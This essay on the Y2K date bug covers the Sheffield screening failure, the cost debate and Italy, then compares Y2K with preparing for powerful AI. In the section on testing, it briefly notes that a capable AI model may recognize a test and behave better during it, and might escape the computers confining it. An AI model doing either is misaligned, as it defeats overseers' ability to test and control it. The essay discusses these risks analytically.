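One of the most harmful known failures occurred at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, where nobody identified it for almost five months. The hospital's laboratory used a program written in 1988 to estimate a pregnant woman's chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. Chozos reconstructs the events in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes* from the official inquiry's 2001 report.

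From January 2000 the program miscalculated mothers' ages. It started with the risk for a woman of the mother's age and adjusted it according to her blood tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her age gives a risk of 1 in 200, her blood results double it to 1 in 100, and the hospital offers further testing above 1 in 250. She would be offered the testing. But if the program got her age wrong and started from 1 in 1,000, the same blood results would give only 1 in 500, and she would be told that her risk was low.

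In mid-January a senior nurse at another hospital noticed that the laboratory was reporting too few high-risk pregnancies. She telephoned, and soon afterward reported the case of an older woman who had been rated low risk, although the service treated every woman over 35 as high risk. A scientist at the laboratory consulted the colleague who had run its Y2K tests, who said they had been done correctly. The scientist did not enter the complaint in the book kept for abnormal results.

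A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern by telephone in late April and May, and then in writing. The laboratory had requested an audit in April, but nobody had carried it out. On 17 May staff in the hospital's own antenatal department asked for corrections to two mothers' dates of birth. The laboratory changed the dates, but the calculated risks stayed the same, which finally made staff suspect the program. They took several more days to reach the man who maintained it. Once he logged on, he found and corrected the fault in 37 minutes.

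By then the laboratory had told 158 high-risk women that their risk was low. Chozos reports that two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* also drew on the inquiry but reported 150 women, four births and two abortions. Chozos analyzed the inquiry's report in much more detail, so the lower number of births is probably right. Thomas writes that a health visitor discovered the fault after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. This is hard to reconcile with The Independent's report that the affected women were 18 to 35 weeks pregnant.

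The inquiry blamed overconfidence after years of successful screening. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* reported that no other British hospital used the software for this purpose, so the laboratory had no other users to warn it. A team on duty at midnight would have seen nothing wrong, since the program kept running and its results looked ordinary.

### Failures before the rollover

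Most of the large American companies Cap Gemini surveyed had experienced a Y2K failure by June 1999. In a typical case, according to Thomas, an insurer sent out renewal offers for cover running from 1996 to 1900.

In the last week of December 1999, credit card terminals made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC began rejecting valid cards in British shops. Some of the terminals used dates four working days ahead when processing a payment, so they had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. The fault affected about 5 percent of the card terminals that British banks supplied, and was largely resolved by the morning of 30 December. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

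A related fault had stopped an aluminum plant on 31 December 1996. Its control system subtracted the day of the year from 366. On the last day of a leap year the result was 0, and the program accepted only positive numbers. The sudden shutdown damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software, heard about it in time to switch to manual control.

### An incomplete record

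The coordination center wanted to know whether services were working, so an agency that fixed a fault before it affected anyone could properly report green. The center's director encouraged people to add remarks about smaller problems, but only some did. The government could not force private companies to report. Koskinen said on 3 January that some of them were probably having glitches and not reporting them. Companies had no reason to report glitches, because doing so could only worry their customers.

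The international record is weaker still. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain, had reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's list cites surveys in which about 5 percent of private British firms had computer failures. The Center (2000) acknowledged that many more glitches had probably occurred than became public. It also listed reassuring the public as an achievement of its reporting system, which gave governments another reason to leave out small failures.

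An official report could omit a fault simply because nobody had recognized it yet. In April 2000 the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) described a "handful of minor Bug failures" across government, all quickly fixed. That passage covered departments rather than hospitals, but the Sheffield program had already been giving wrong results for three months when the report appeared.

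The lists also contain incidents that may have had nothing to do with Y2K. The Senate committee could not verify each case or confirm its cause. Its examples include a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a problem with Minneapolis's emergency telephone system on 30 January caused by a system upgrade. Officials at the coordination center found that some stories were false, including an internet report about a hospital dispensing system.

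Other stories seem to have been exaggerated in retelling. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee's list includes faults at nuclear plants in all four countries but mentions no reactor shutdowns. The most serious fault, in Ukraine, cut power generation by 45 percent, while the seven American plants listed had only minor faults in non-safety systems. The figure of 15 may have started as a count of plants with any fault.

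Failures of replacement systems are particularly hard to count. Thomas recalled that many companies had cut testing short to meet the deadline, and that the resulting failures were rarely publicized as Y2K failures. One Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government. The company had installed its new system in a hurry because of Y2K, but if the system handled every date correctly, a list of date faults would omit the failure.

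## Was the effort needed?

Measuring what the repairs prevented would have required letting the same systems reach 2000 unrepaired and counting the failures, which nobody did. The quiet rollover does not show whether the repairs were needed, because people who trusted the repairs and people who thought the fault was trivial had both predicted it.

The two sides have had to argue from weaker evidence, such as tests with clocks set forward and the experience of countries and firms that did little. They have also often argued about different claims. One is that the date fault was real but few systems needed repair in advance. Another is that critical systems did need it but organizations spent far too much on the rest. John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland and one of the most persistent critics, accepted that some critical systems needed repair. Martyn Thomas, the former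 Deloitte consultant, defended the effort but accepted that suppliers and consultants had exaggerated the danger.

### Quiggin's case

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that organizations had wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K. He had made a similar argument in the Australian press in 1999, so his view did not rest on hindsight alone.

Quiggin started from the premise that programs had always contained bugs and that organizations had learned to work around them. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers added independent safeguards, such as a level-crossing gate that drops shut when it loses power. Date calculations were a notorious source of error, so a competent designer would not have let anything vital depend on them. Less competent programmers must have made mistakes in every leap year since the 1960s, but Quiggin saw no publicity about them and inferred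 that they had been minor.

He thought embedded systems were even less likely to fail. Replacing a device's battery would reset its date, so a device that needed the right date to work would already have broken down.

Quiggin also pointed to the dates that passed quietly in 1999. Commentators had predicted failures on 1 January and 9 September, and many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. He cited a Gartner estimate that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he reasoned, the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures, even without further repairs. The rollover itself then caused little trouble, even in countries and small firms that had done almost nothing to prepare.

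He concluded that organizations should have repaired in advance the few mission-critical systems that had to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system, and fixed nearly everything else only if it failed.

| | Monthly sales report | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking and repairing in advance | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of failure if left alone | 10% | 90% |
| Cost of repair after a failure | $3,000 | $600,000 |
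| Damage until it works again | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Expected cost of waiting | $400 | $2.34 million |

The expected cost of waiting is the chance of failure multiplied by the combined cost of the repair and the damage. The company should leave the sales report alone and repair the payroll.

Another reason to leave harmless faults alone is that fixes can introduce new defects. According to AgileConnection, Capers Jones estimated from audits of Y2K projects that every hundred fixes added seven that testing did not catch. Repairing a wrong date on an internal report could therefore do more harm than good.

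But the table treats each system separately, and many of a large organization's systems could fail at once. If one programmer takes three days to repair a program, 50 programmers need 60 working days to repair 1,000 programs that fail in the same week.

### What the tests found

Tests that set the clocks of unrepaired systems forward to 2000 provide the closest evidence of what would have happened without repairs. Thomas collected several examples. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran a similar test at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would let nobody in or out and the time clocks stopped working. The British defense ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. The US Coast Guard found errors that could have caused ships to lose steering control.

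The same ministry identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, according to the UK Government. It reported that 35 percent needed fixing and 18 percent needed major work. The telephone company Bell Atlantic had spent close to $400 million, and its Paul Lacouture told Nextgov (1999) that testing had turned up "some serious issues that needed to be corrected".

Koskinen, of the President's Council, went much further in the Office of International Information Programs' January 2000 interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* If everyone had stopped work two years earlier, he said, "the world as we knew it would end". He meant that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed, and telephone and some power systems would have deteriorated over time. He added that Los Angeles County estimated about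 60 percent of its computerized systems would have stopped.

All these witnesses had led, sold or paid for Y2K work, and Koskinen's prediction cannot be checked. The tests are harder to dismiss, and they show that the fault was real and could stop important equipment, but not always that waiting to repair it would have done much harm. Chrysler could have propped its doors open. The Swedish reactor moved to a safe state, much as Quiggin would have expected, although an unplanned shutdown in midwinter would have cost the utility money. The missile and the ships are stronger examples, because a crew that discovers such a fault in use may not get the chance to repair it.

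For banks, the difficulty was how long repairs took. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), Ross Anderson described a British clearing bank where he had worked in 1986, which was installing an American accounting package that used two-digit years. His boss warned that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before 2000, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary current accounts, but senior managers refused to reconsider. The bank eventually spent a great deal of money on the problem, because it had modified the package so heavily that it could not install the corrected version without first removing most of its own changes. If the bank had started repairs only when accounts failed, customers might have waited months for correct balances.

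The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in its final report that the whole effort had been justified and the spending necessary, because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that doing less was too risky. The committee was defending the decision as it looked at the time. Quiggin mostly asked what the money had achieved, though he also thought that officials should have changed course during 1999.

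### Italy and the other late starters

Critics of the effort cite Italy most often. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italian organizations repaired only critical systems, and most Y2K specialists considered even those repairs inadequate. In November, a British organization called Taskforce 2000 advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the rollover. None of those countries suffered serious disruption.

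This surprised many people who had worked on the problem. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report from just after the rollover, quoted Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international banking group on Y2K. She said the question was "plaguing all of us, although some people won't admit it".

One common answer is that other countries depended less on computers. Quiggin called this absurd for a country as rich as Italy, and added that if the standard account was right, places that still relied on old mainframes should have had the most trouble. His objection holds for Italy but not for much of the developing world, where, according to Koskinen, many power and telephone systems used analog controls that did not track the date. The Pentagon's John Hamre conceded that its analysts might have assumed that the rest of the world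 did business the way Americans did.

Italy did spend money on Y2K, however. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared 50 countries by their spending per telephone line. It used lines as a rough measure of how many computer systems each country had, since no good count of computers existed. In the figures for 1999 that Thomas quotes, the United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

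If Americans had spent at the Italian rate that year, they would have saved about $17 billion. The gap was probably wider over the whole effort. IDC estimated that Americans had already spent $79 billion by the end of 1998, before Italy's official Y2K body had met.

Some of the gap exists because late repairs were cheaper. The Center reported that fixing mainframe code cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996 but only a few pennies by the end, thanks to better tools. Late starters could also use other people's test results. Quiggin found this explanation inconsistent with the earlier insistence that every organization had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia had not waited too, if borrowing others' results worked so well.

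Rankin (2000) offered a partial answer in *Y2K*, a column published in New Zealand that week. American companies designed most of the world's hardware and software, so a problem fixed in the United States was often fixed everywhere. This holds for commercial products but not for the programs an Italian bank had written for itself. Australia might well have saved money by starting later. The United States could not have, because somebody had to make the tools and test the elevators first. Koskinen thought that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the major banks would never have finished.

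Multinational companies did some of the work in countries that had started late. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget included money to help its Asian suppliers find possible faults and to pay overtime to staff who supported paging and radio networks in Italy over New Year's. The Senate committee thought forecasters had underestimated the influence of multinationals, but it gave no estimate of its size.

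The committee also wrote that most repairs abroad were temporary clock rollbacks, and that many utilities and companies switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. Quiggin's article doesn't discuss the rollbacks or these precautions. They matter because a power company that set its computers back to 1972 would get through New Year's Eve without trouble whether or not its software could handle 2000. Its experience shows that there was a cheap way to avoid failure, at least for a while, but not that the fault was harmless.

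Italy did roughly what Quiggin recommended, repairing critical systems and doing little about the rest. Its quiet rollover is good evidence that this policy could work by 1999, when the tools existed and other countries had tested the equipment. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if every country had tried the same policy in 1996.

### Organizations that could wait

The best evidence on small organizations comes from Cambridge University, where Anderson sat on the Y2K committee. He published his findings on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the rollover. The university had more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges, whose activities included catering, patient care and running particle accelerators. He thought they resembled a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Each was to list its systems, decide which were critical, and test those or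 ask the supplier about them.

Most systems were fine, and most of the others, chiefly personal computers, needed only to have the date reset by hand in January. The university had to replace some equipment, including laboratory radiation counters, two building access systems and three burglar alarms. Anderson found none of these that would have caused a catastrophe if the fault had gone unnoticed until the new year. If an electronic door failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

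Anderson concluded that the typical small business owner, who was doing nothing about Y2K, was probably acting rationally. He thought most of the preparation effort had been wasted, much of it on letters to suppliers, whose lawyers made sure they promised nothing in reply. Some departments also took advantage of Y2K by asking to replace computer models that others planned only to reset, and one wanted a new microwave oven for its staff room.

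Cambridge benefited from other people's repairs. Some of its most expensive equipment, such as its magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without software patches that the manufacturers had already supplied. A later defender of the effort argued in The Conversation that this was true in general, and that people who did not prepare "were protected thanks to the efforts of those who did". The scanners support that claim, but the computers that needed only a new date in January do not, since their owners could have managed without anyone's help.

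The President's Council attributed the lack of reports from small firms partly to their reluctance to mention problems they had quickly fixed. It noted that companies had many failures before the rollover and that the public saw almost none of them. Quiggin replied that most small businesses must therefore have used fix on failure successfully. He was probably right about small businesses. Koskinen himself said that a lot of people had dealt with the problem "in an ad hoc way, at the end" and had come through well.

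Anderson already had a reason to doubt predictions of ruin. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies that sold backup computers and recovery services had warned that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. A bomb at Bishopsgate in London later destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks could not reach their data for days, but no firm was reported to have closed. This is good evidence that businesses can cope without computers for longer than vendors claim. However, those firms could recover by running their old programs on new machines, which would not fix a date fault because the backup copies would contain it too.

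### The quiet dates of 1999

Quiggin's argument from the dates that passed without trouble in 1999 is weaker than his argument from small firms, because those dates did not test the same fault. People worried about 9 September because programmers might have used a row of nines as a special marker, much as some used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file. A program with two-digit years and no such marker would work normally on 9/9/99 but could still fail the following January, when it first had to subtract 99 from 00.

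The start of a new financial year was a better test, since accounting programs had to handle a year labeled 00. But the computer's clock still read 1999, so faults in clocks and in equipment that measured intervals would not yet appear. A quiet year was also partly the result of earlier repairs. Programs that used future dates had run into the problem first, and their owners had often fixed them first. Federal agencies, for example, had reported most of their mission-critical systems ready by February.

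There is also a statistical limit to what one can infer from zero critical failures in 1999. Even if the true average for that year had been three, there was about a 5 percent chance that none would occur. By Quiggin's own ratio of roughly two to one, the expected number in 2000 would then have been five or six. That would still have been far from the collapse that the most alarmed forecasters expected, so the 1999 record did give officials good reason to discount their predictions.

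His argument about leap years has a counterexample. A leap-year error shut down the aluminum plant on the last day of 1996, so such bugs were not always too small to matter.

### How many chips would fail?

Forecasts for embedded systems changed more than any others. In late 1998 and early 1999, according to the Senate committee, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, an analysis of test results had cut that to 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. Koskinen estimated that the world had 30 to 50 billion chips. On that count, the forecast fell from between 600 million and 1.5 billion failures to between 300,000 and 500,000.

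The lower figure was not entirely new. Tech Monitor reported that in a talk before the rollover, Gartner analyst Kyte put the odds of failure at one in 100,000 for microcontrollers, the simple chips in household appliances. He offered to eat any fax machine that stopped working at midnight. NZ Herald gave the same figure but added that Gartner expected at least 7 percent of more complex microprocessors to cause temporary problems at the rollover and 2 percent to keep malfunctioning afterward.

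The committee's two figures may therefore describe different groups of chips. If forecasters in early 1999 counted mainly processors connected to a clock, and later counted all chips, the rate would have dropped even if nobody had learned anything. Thomas cites tests by the food company Kraft that show how much this choice matters. Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About three of those had a Y2K fault, a failure rate of 4 percent among the controllers that used dates, or 0.4 percent among all of them.

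People learned a great deal, but at different times in different industries. Koskinen recalled that everyone had assumed elevators were at risk until about a year of testing showed otherwise. On 4 March 1999 the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion announced a survey showing that the problem affected few building systems, though the Council still called readiness work critical. In mid-1999, American chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency published a list of the plant systems at risk, so owners of other equipment could largely stop worrying. This timing fits Quiggin's view that the evidence was decisive by then. The earlier tests supplied much of that evidence, so the timing does not show that they were a mistake.

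The search for chips sometimes led to real faults elsewhere. At airports, the control system that set the cycles of runway lights depended on the date, although the chips in the lights did not. But many of the faults testers found in equipment would have done little damage. The International Y2K Cooperation Center observed that a "failure" in electricity or telephone equipment often meant that managers received incorrect information while the service continued. It thought people had too seldom asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

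The chips matter less to the argument about money than they did to public fear. Even if every search for them had been useless, IDC's total for American spending would be the same, because it left them out. The reasons for repairing payrolls and bank accounts would also be the same.

### Blame and lawsuits

Quiggin attributes the overspending to how organizations assign blame. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for the savings but might lose the job if something broke. Repairing everything carried almost no risk for the manager, because a quiet rollover would look like success. Koskinen defended the spending but described a manager's position in much the same way. He said that after a major failure in January 2000, nobody would have accepted the answer "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

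Lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Miklovic (1998), in *How much will Y2K cost you?*, warned equipment makers that some estimates put the legal costs above the cost of all the repairs. Jurors could easily understand the fault, and everyone knew the date in advance. Quiggin thought a company that had skipped repairs and then suffered a breakdown was virtually certain to lose in court. Auditors also pressed companies to act. According to Thomas, most had told their clients by 1997 that they would want assurances about critical systems before approving the accounts. Some suppliers exploited this by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to replace it.

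Few lawsuits followed, but that does not refute the argument, since managers were responding to what they feared in 1998. Differences between countries are stronger evidence against it. Quiggin held that only English-speaking countries mounted a large official response, partly because they relied more on lawsuits to settle blame. Yet Sweden had the highest spending on the Center's index, well above the United States, and Denmark and the Netherlands may have matched American spending per person. None of the three is English-speaking or has the common-law tradition he described. Dependence on computers seems to explain their spending better than fear of lawsuits does.

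The incentives Quiggin described, even where they existed, show only that managers would have been willing to overspend. Koskinen replied that large companies were not naive and that their budgets had grown because the work proved harder than expected. The federal estimate, for instance, rose from under $3 billion to $8.5 billion. But a budget can grow because a problem is difficult or because nobody dares to refuse more money, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

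### The missing evaluation

A proper study after the rollover might have settled some of this. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of it ran to 17 pages and did not try to compare costs with benefits. The final report of the President's Council was about 30 pages long and mostly covered the Council's own activities. In *The misallocation of scepticism*, a 2006 post on the blog Crooked Timber, Quiggin wrote that he knew of no peer-reviewed assessment of how serious the problem had been.

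Researchers could have compared similar organizations that spent very different amounts. Anderson knew of one British water company spending about £30 million on Y2K and a similar one spending roughly 1 percent as much, and he doubted that their systems differed enough to justify the gap. A study of what went wrong at each in January 2000 would have been better evidence than statements from national coordinators, but by spring the people who kept the records were moving to other jobs.

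Academics since then have mostly tried to explain why people acted. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) found little discussion of whether the cost was justified, and the usual answer was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side". They treated Y2K as a case of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible danger before science is certain about it. They were surprised that the governments and corporations championing the principle in this case routinely rejected the same reasoning about global warming.

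*Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* is more critical. It groups the responses to the millennium bug and to terrorism as examples of a culture that plans for whatever might happen and pays less attention to how likely it is. That description fits the checks on microwave ovens well, but not a bank that had run its own programs with the clock set forward and found that they failed.

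### How much of the money was well spent?

The UK Government's report of April 2000 contains one of the few estimates of what failure would have cost. It said that a breakdown of the main tax collection systems would have reduced the Treasury's income by £10 million to £15 million a day, and that dealing with it could have cost up to ten times the £30 million the tax authority had spent on Y2K. On those figures, the repairs were worthwhile if the chance of such a breakdown without them was more than 10 percent. A chance that high is plausible for a system full of dates, although the estimate came from the department that had spent the money.

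Rankin went further and argued that the benefits of the whole effort exceeded its costs. He wrote that by December 1999 the chance of a major failure was at most one in twenty, and that a quiet rollover would not make preparing a mistake, just as a year without a fire does not make buying insurance a mistake. The one-in-twenty figure described the risk left after the repairs, so it cannot show what the repairs were worth. He also argued that the world's old software needed a general review, which no private company would have paid for without a deadline because so much of the benefit went to others. He called the return on this investment high "though unmeasurable", but if it cannot be measured, nobody can tell whether half the money would have bought most of the benefit.

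Twenty-five years after the rollover, Quiggin reported in *Y2K* that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind. He still thought most systems had needed no more attention than any other buggy software. Several programmers disagreed in the comments. One had worked on software for medical laboratories and recalled finding faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure would have left a dangerous backlog.

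Quiggin answered that this confirmed his view, since he had always made an exception for critical systems. He had formed his opinion while serving on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, where official advice included checking the microwaves. By then, the argument had moved from laboratories and microwaves to the ordinary business programs in between. When another commenter raised the cost of cleaning up miscalculated capital gains taxes, Quiggin replied that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly fix them afterward. Nobody has worked out how much of the spending went on such programs.

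The same commenter, who had worked on Google's search engine, pointed out that finding a fault can take much longer than correcting it. He and an excellent programmer had once spent more than a month tracking down a single fault. Fix on failure also depends on someone noticing that a program has failed. The screening program in Sheffield gave wrong results for almost five months before it was repaired, which took 37 minutes.

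## How Y2K compares with preparing for an AI crisis

People who work on AI safety use the term "crunch time" for a short period, perhaps a few months to a few years, just before or during the arrival of very powerful AI. Some of them expect to do most of the important safety work then, because they will have the dangerous systems, or similar ones, to study. They also expect AI to do much of the work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that all the leading AI companies have essentially the same safety plan, which is to move much of AI's labor from speeding up progress to protective work once AI starts to automate AI research.

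*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, concedes that this reasoning has some logic but scorns the idea that earlier work is marginal. The value of early work depends largely on how human and AI research combine. If AI research simply adds to human research, ten units of early human work hardly matter beside a thousand from AI, but if AI multiplies what people already understand, doubling that understanding beforehand doubles the result.

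Y2K is an obvious comparison because organizations left so much of the repair work to the end. By IDC's figures, Americans spent more than three-quarters of their Y2K money in the last three years before the rollover. But unlike people preparing for an AI crisis, they knew exactly when the problem would arrive.

### A deadline that moves

Y2K forecasters revised their estimates of how much would fail, but the date was fixed, whereas forecasters of powerful AI keep revising when they expect it to arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead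 wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later they revised their forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

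Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, or about 2 to the power 0.8. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been below 4 percent.

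However, METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which the same conversion turns into an effect of 1.2 to 2.4. The forecasters' methods also gave different dates, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

A repair schedule can't easily accommodate changes like these. The pension agency in the triage example repaired work permits first and pensions second, and finished both on time. If it had learned in September 1998, with the permits done, that pension payments would fail in January 1999 instead of January 2000, it would have had four months for a 14-month repair. Its plan worked only because it knew both dates. Without them, it would probably have started with the pensions, which mattered most, and let the permits fail.

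Because the date of an AI crisis isn't fixed, people may be able to postpone it, which was impossible with the year 2000. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow their most advanced work, ideally across the whole industry, until governments reach an international agreement.

An uncertain date also makes early warnings more valuable. Cotra wants much better ones, but she says companies resist sharing the necessary information because of concerns about competition, intellectual property and publicity. Companies had similar reasons to keep quiet about Y2K until Congress gave them some legal protection in 1998. Cotra thinks public disclosure may be essential because small government agencies could not interpret the evidence fast enough alone.

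### The fault, the tests and the workforce

Y2K programmers often had trouble finding dates, but they could easily describe the fault, which was that programs treated the year 00 as earlier than 99. There is no comparably simple description of what goes wrong in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A modern AI model's behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers that training adjusts, so there is no faulty line for a scanning tool to flag, and researchers have to work out what is wrong as well as where.

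Testing is harder too. Chrysler could set a plant's clocks forward and see which doors stayed shut, but nobody can yet test the abilities that next year's AI models will have. Tests on today's models provide some evidence, though more capable models may fail in new ways. A date routine also works the same way in a test as in real use, whereas a capable AI model may recognize a test and behave better during it. Some safety measures are easier to check. For example, engineers can test whether a model can escape from the computers that confine it, although a more capable model might find a way out that they missed.

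Y2K managers could draw on several groups of trained people, including retirees, Indian programmers with years of mainframe experience and their own staff on other projects. AI safety has no retirees with experience aligning a superhuman system. Some people in the field have proposed a reserve of volunteers who would drop their other work when crunch time began, but someone would have to decide when that was. A list of names may also be of little use by itself, since employers had hired only about 1 percent of the people in Bill Payson's Y2K databank.

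Employers relied mostly on their existing staff for Y2K work. An AI company would do the equivalent by moving its own researchers from making models more capable to making them safe. By 1999, Y2K managers could usually get staff transferred from other projects, but an AI company racing its competitors may not think its other projects can wait.

Date repair was easy to split among many programmers because they could apply the same rule to different programs. Some AI safety work can be split up in the same way, such as testing one model on thousands of tasks. Working out why a model pursues goals that nobody intended is more like debugging, because each discovery may depend on the one before it. A thousand new researchers might not finish that work much sooner than a hundred.

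### Y2K as a model, and as a reason to relax

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post based on Martyn Thomas's lecture, presents Y2K as a success that people facing advanced AI should hope to repeat. It suggests that Y2K went better than the COVID pandemic because no new variants of the date fault appeared after the repairs, the work had a definite end, and people could change the date on their systems to see what would happen if they did nothing. One commenter thought this last factor must have been decisive. Another pointed out that companies had about three years to fit the work into their budgets, while governments had about three weeks in March 2020.

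The explanation is convincing, but it makes Y2K a poor model for alignment. Developers keep releasing new AI models, so a repair to one may not work on the next. The work has no obvious end, and no test shows what would happen without it. AI looks more like the pandemic by the post's criteria. The advice to start early on work with long lead times still applies, and Cotra also recommends it.

Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, similarly argues that nobody wanted two-digit years to break banking software, whereas millions of people are deliberately making AI more powerful, and no known patch fixes alignment. Bryan also complains that AI risk is always "five years away". That was a fair criticism of some older forecasts, but the AI Futures Project's forecast date has come much closer in the past year.

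Loeb (2026), a historian of technology, draws a different lesson from Y2K in *New Initials, Old Issues*. Two-digit years became entrenched partly through dull technical standards that governments and industry adopted to save money, and by the 1990s even people who never used a computer depended on systems that used them. Loeb would rather people focused on how banks, telephone companies and the oil industry are building AI into their operations than on stories about the end of the world. This is a good argument for keeping an inventory of where AI is used. It does not make the worst scenarios less likely, and Loeb says that Y2K cannot be used to determine whether they will happen.

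Other commentators, on the left and the right, use Y2K as evidence that people are exaggerating the danger of AI. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the date fault was real but argues that fear of it created a spending frenzy, which corporations are now repeating with AI. Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, and Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, make the comparison from the right. Strom also sees circumstantial evidence that somebody planned the AI panic and staged the incidents behind it, but concedes there is no direct proof.

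The quiet rollover to 2000 is weak evidence that warnings about AI are exaggerated, because people still dispute whether it would have been quiet without the repairs. Even if most of the Y2K money was wasted, that would show only that experts can overestimate a technical danger, and they might be underestimating the danger from AI.

Y2K and AI are more alike in their incentives. Firms that sold Y2K advice profited from alarm, and AI companies may benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. But this does not explain why forecasters would ask those companies to pause. Companies that feared Y2K paid to remove the fault, while most AI spending goes toward more powerful systems, so heavy spending on AI does not show that anyone is spending too much on safety.

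### Replacing the world's encryption

Y2K much more closely resembles the effort to replace the encryption that protects bank transfers, websites and software updates. Much of this encryption depends on math problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve but a large quantum computer could solve quickly. Experts used to think such a machine would need millions of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Daly reported that researchers at the California Institute of Technology lowered the estimate in 2026 to between 10,000 and 20,000, which IBM expects to reach as early as 2029 or 2030. Organizations are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that cryptographers believe are hard for both kinds of computer.

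Nobody knows when the quantum computer will arrive, so governments and companies have set their own deadlines. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for American national security systems, originally aimed to fully implement post-quantum algorithms by 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). A presidential order of June 2026 gave the most important federal systems much less time (Ars Technica, *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, 2026). TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* lists several of the other dates below.

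| Deadline | Who set it | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | NSA | New purchases for national security systems |
| 2029 | Google | Its own encryption |
| End of 2030 | White House | How important federal systems agree on secret keys |
| End of 2031 | White House | How the same systems sign messages and software |
| 2034 | G7 countries | Full migration |
| 2035 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Full migration |

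The deadline is earlier for anything that must stay secret. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) warns that adversaries may copy encrypted data now and read it once they have a quantum computer. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA says this collection has already begun. If the computer arrives in year *Q*, a message that must stay secret for *n* years is at risk if sent after *Q* − *n*. For example, if it arrives in 2032, a medical record that must stay private for 20 years is at risk if sent after 2012. The same subtraction gave the year in which a program calculating dates *n* years ahead first had to handle 2000. A bank could repair its mortgage program after the first failure, but nobody can take back a message that an adversary has copied.

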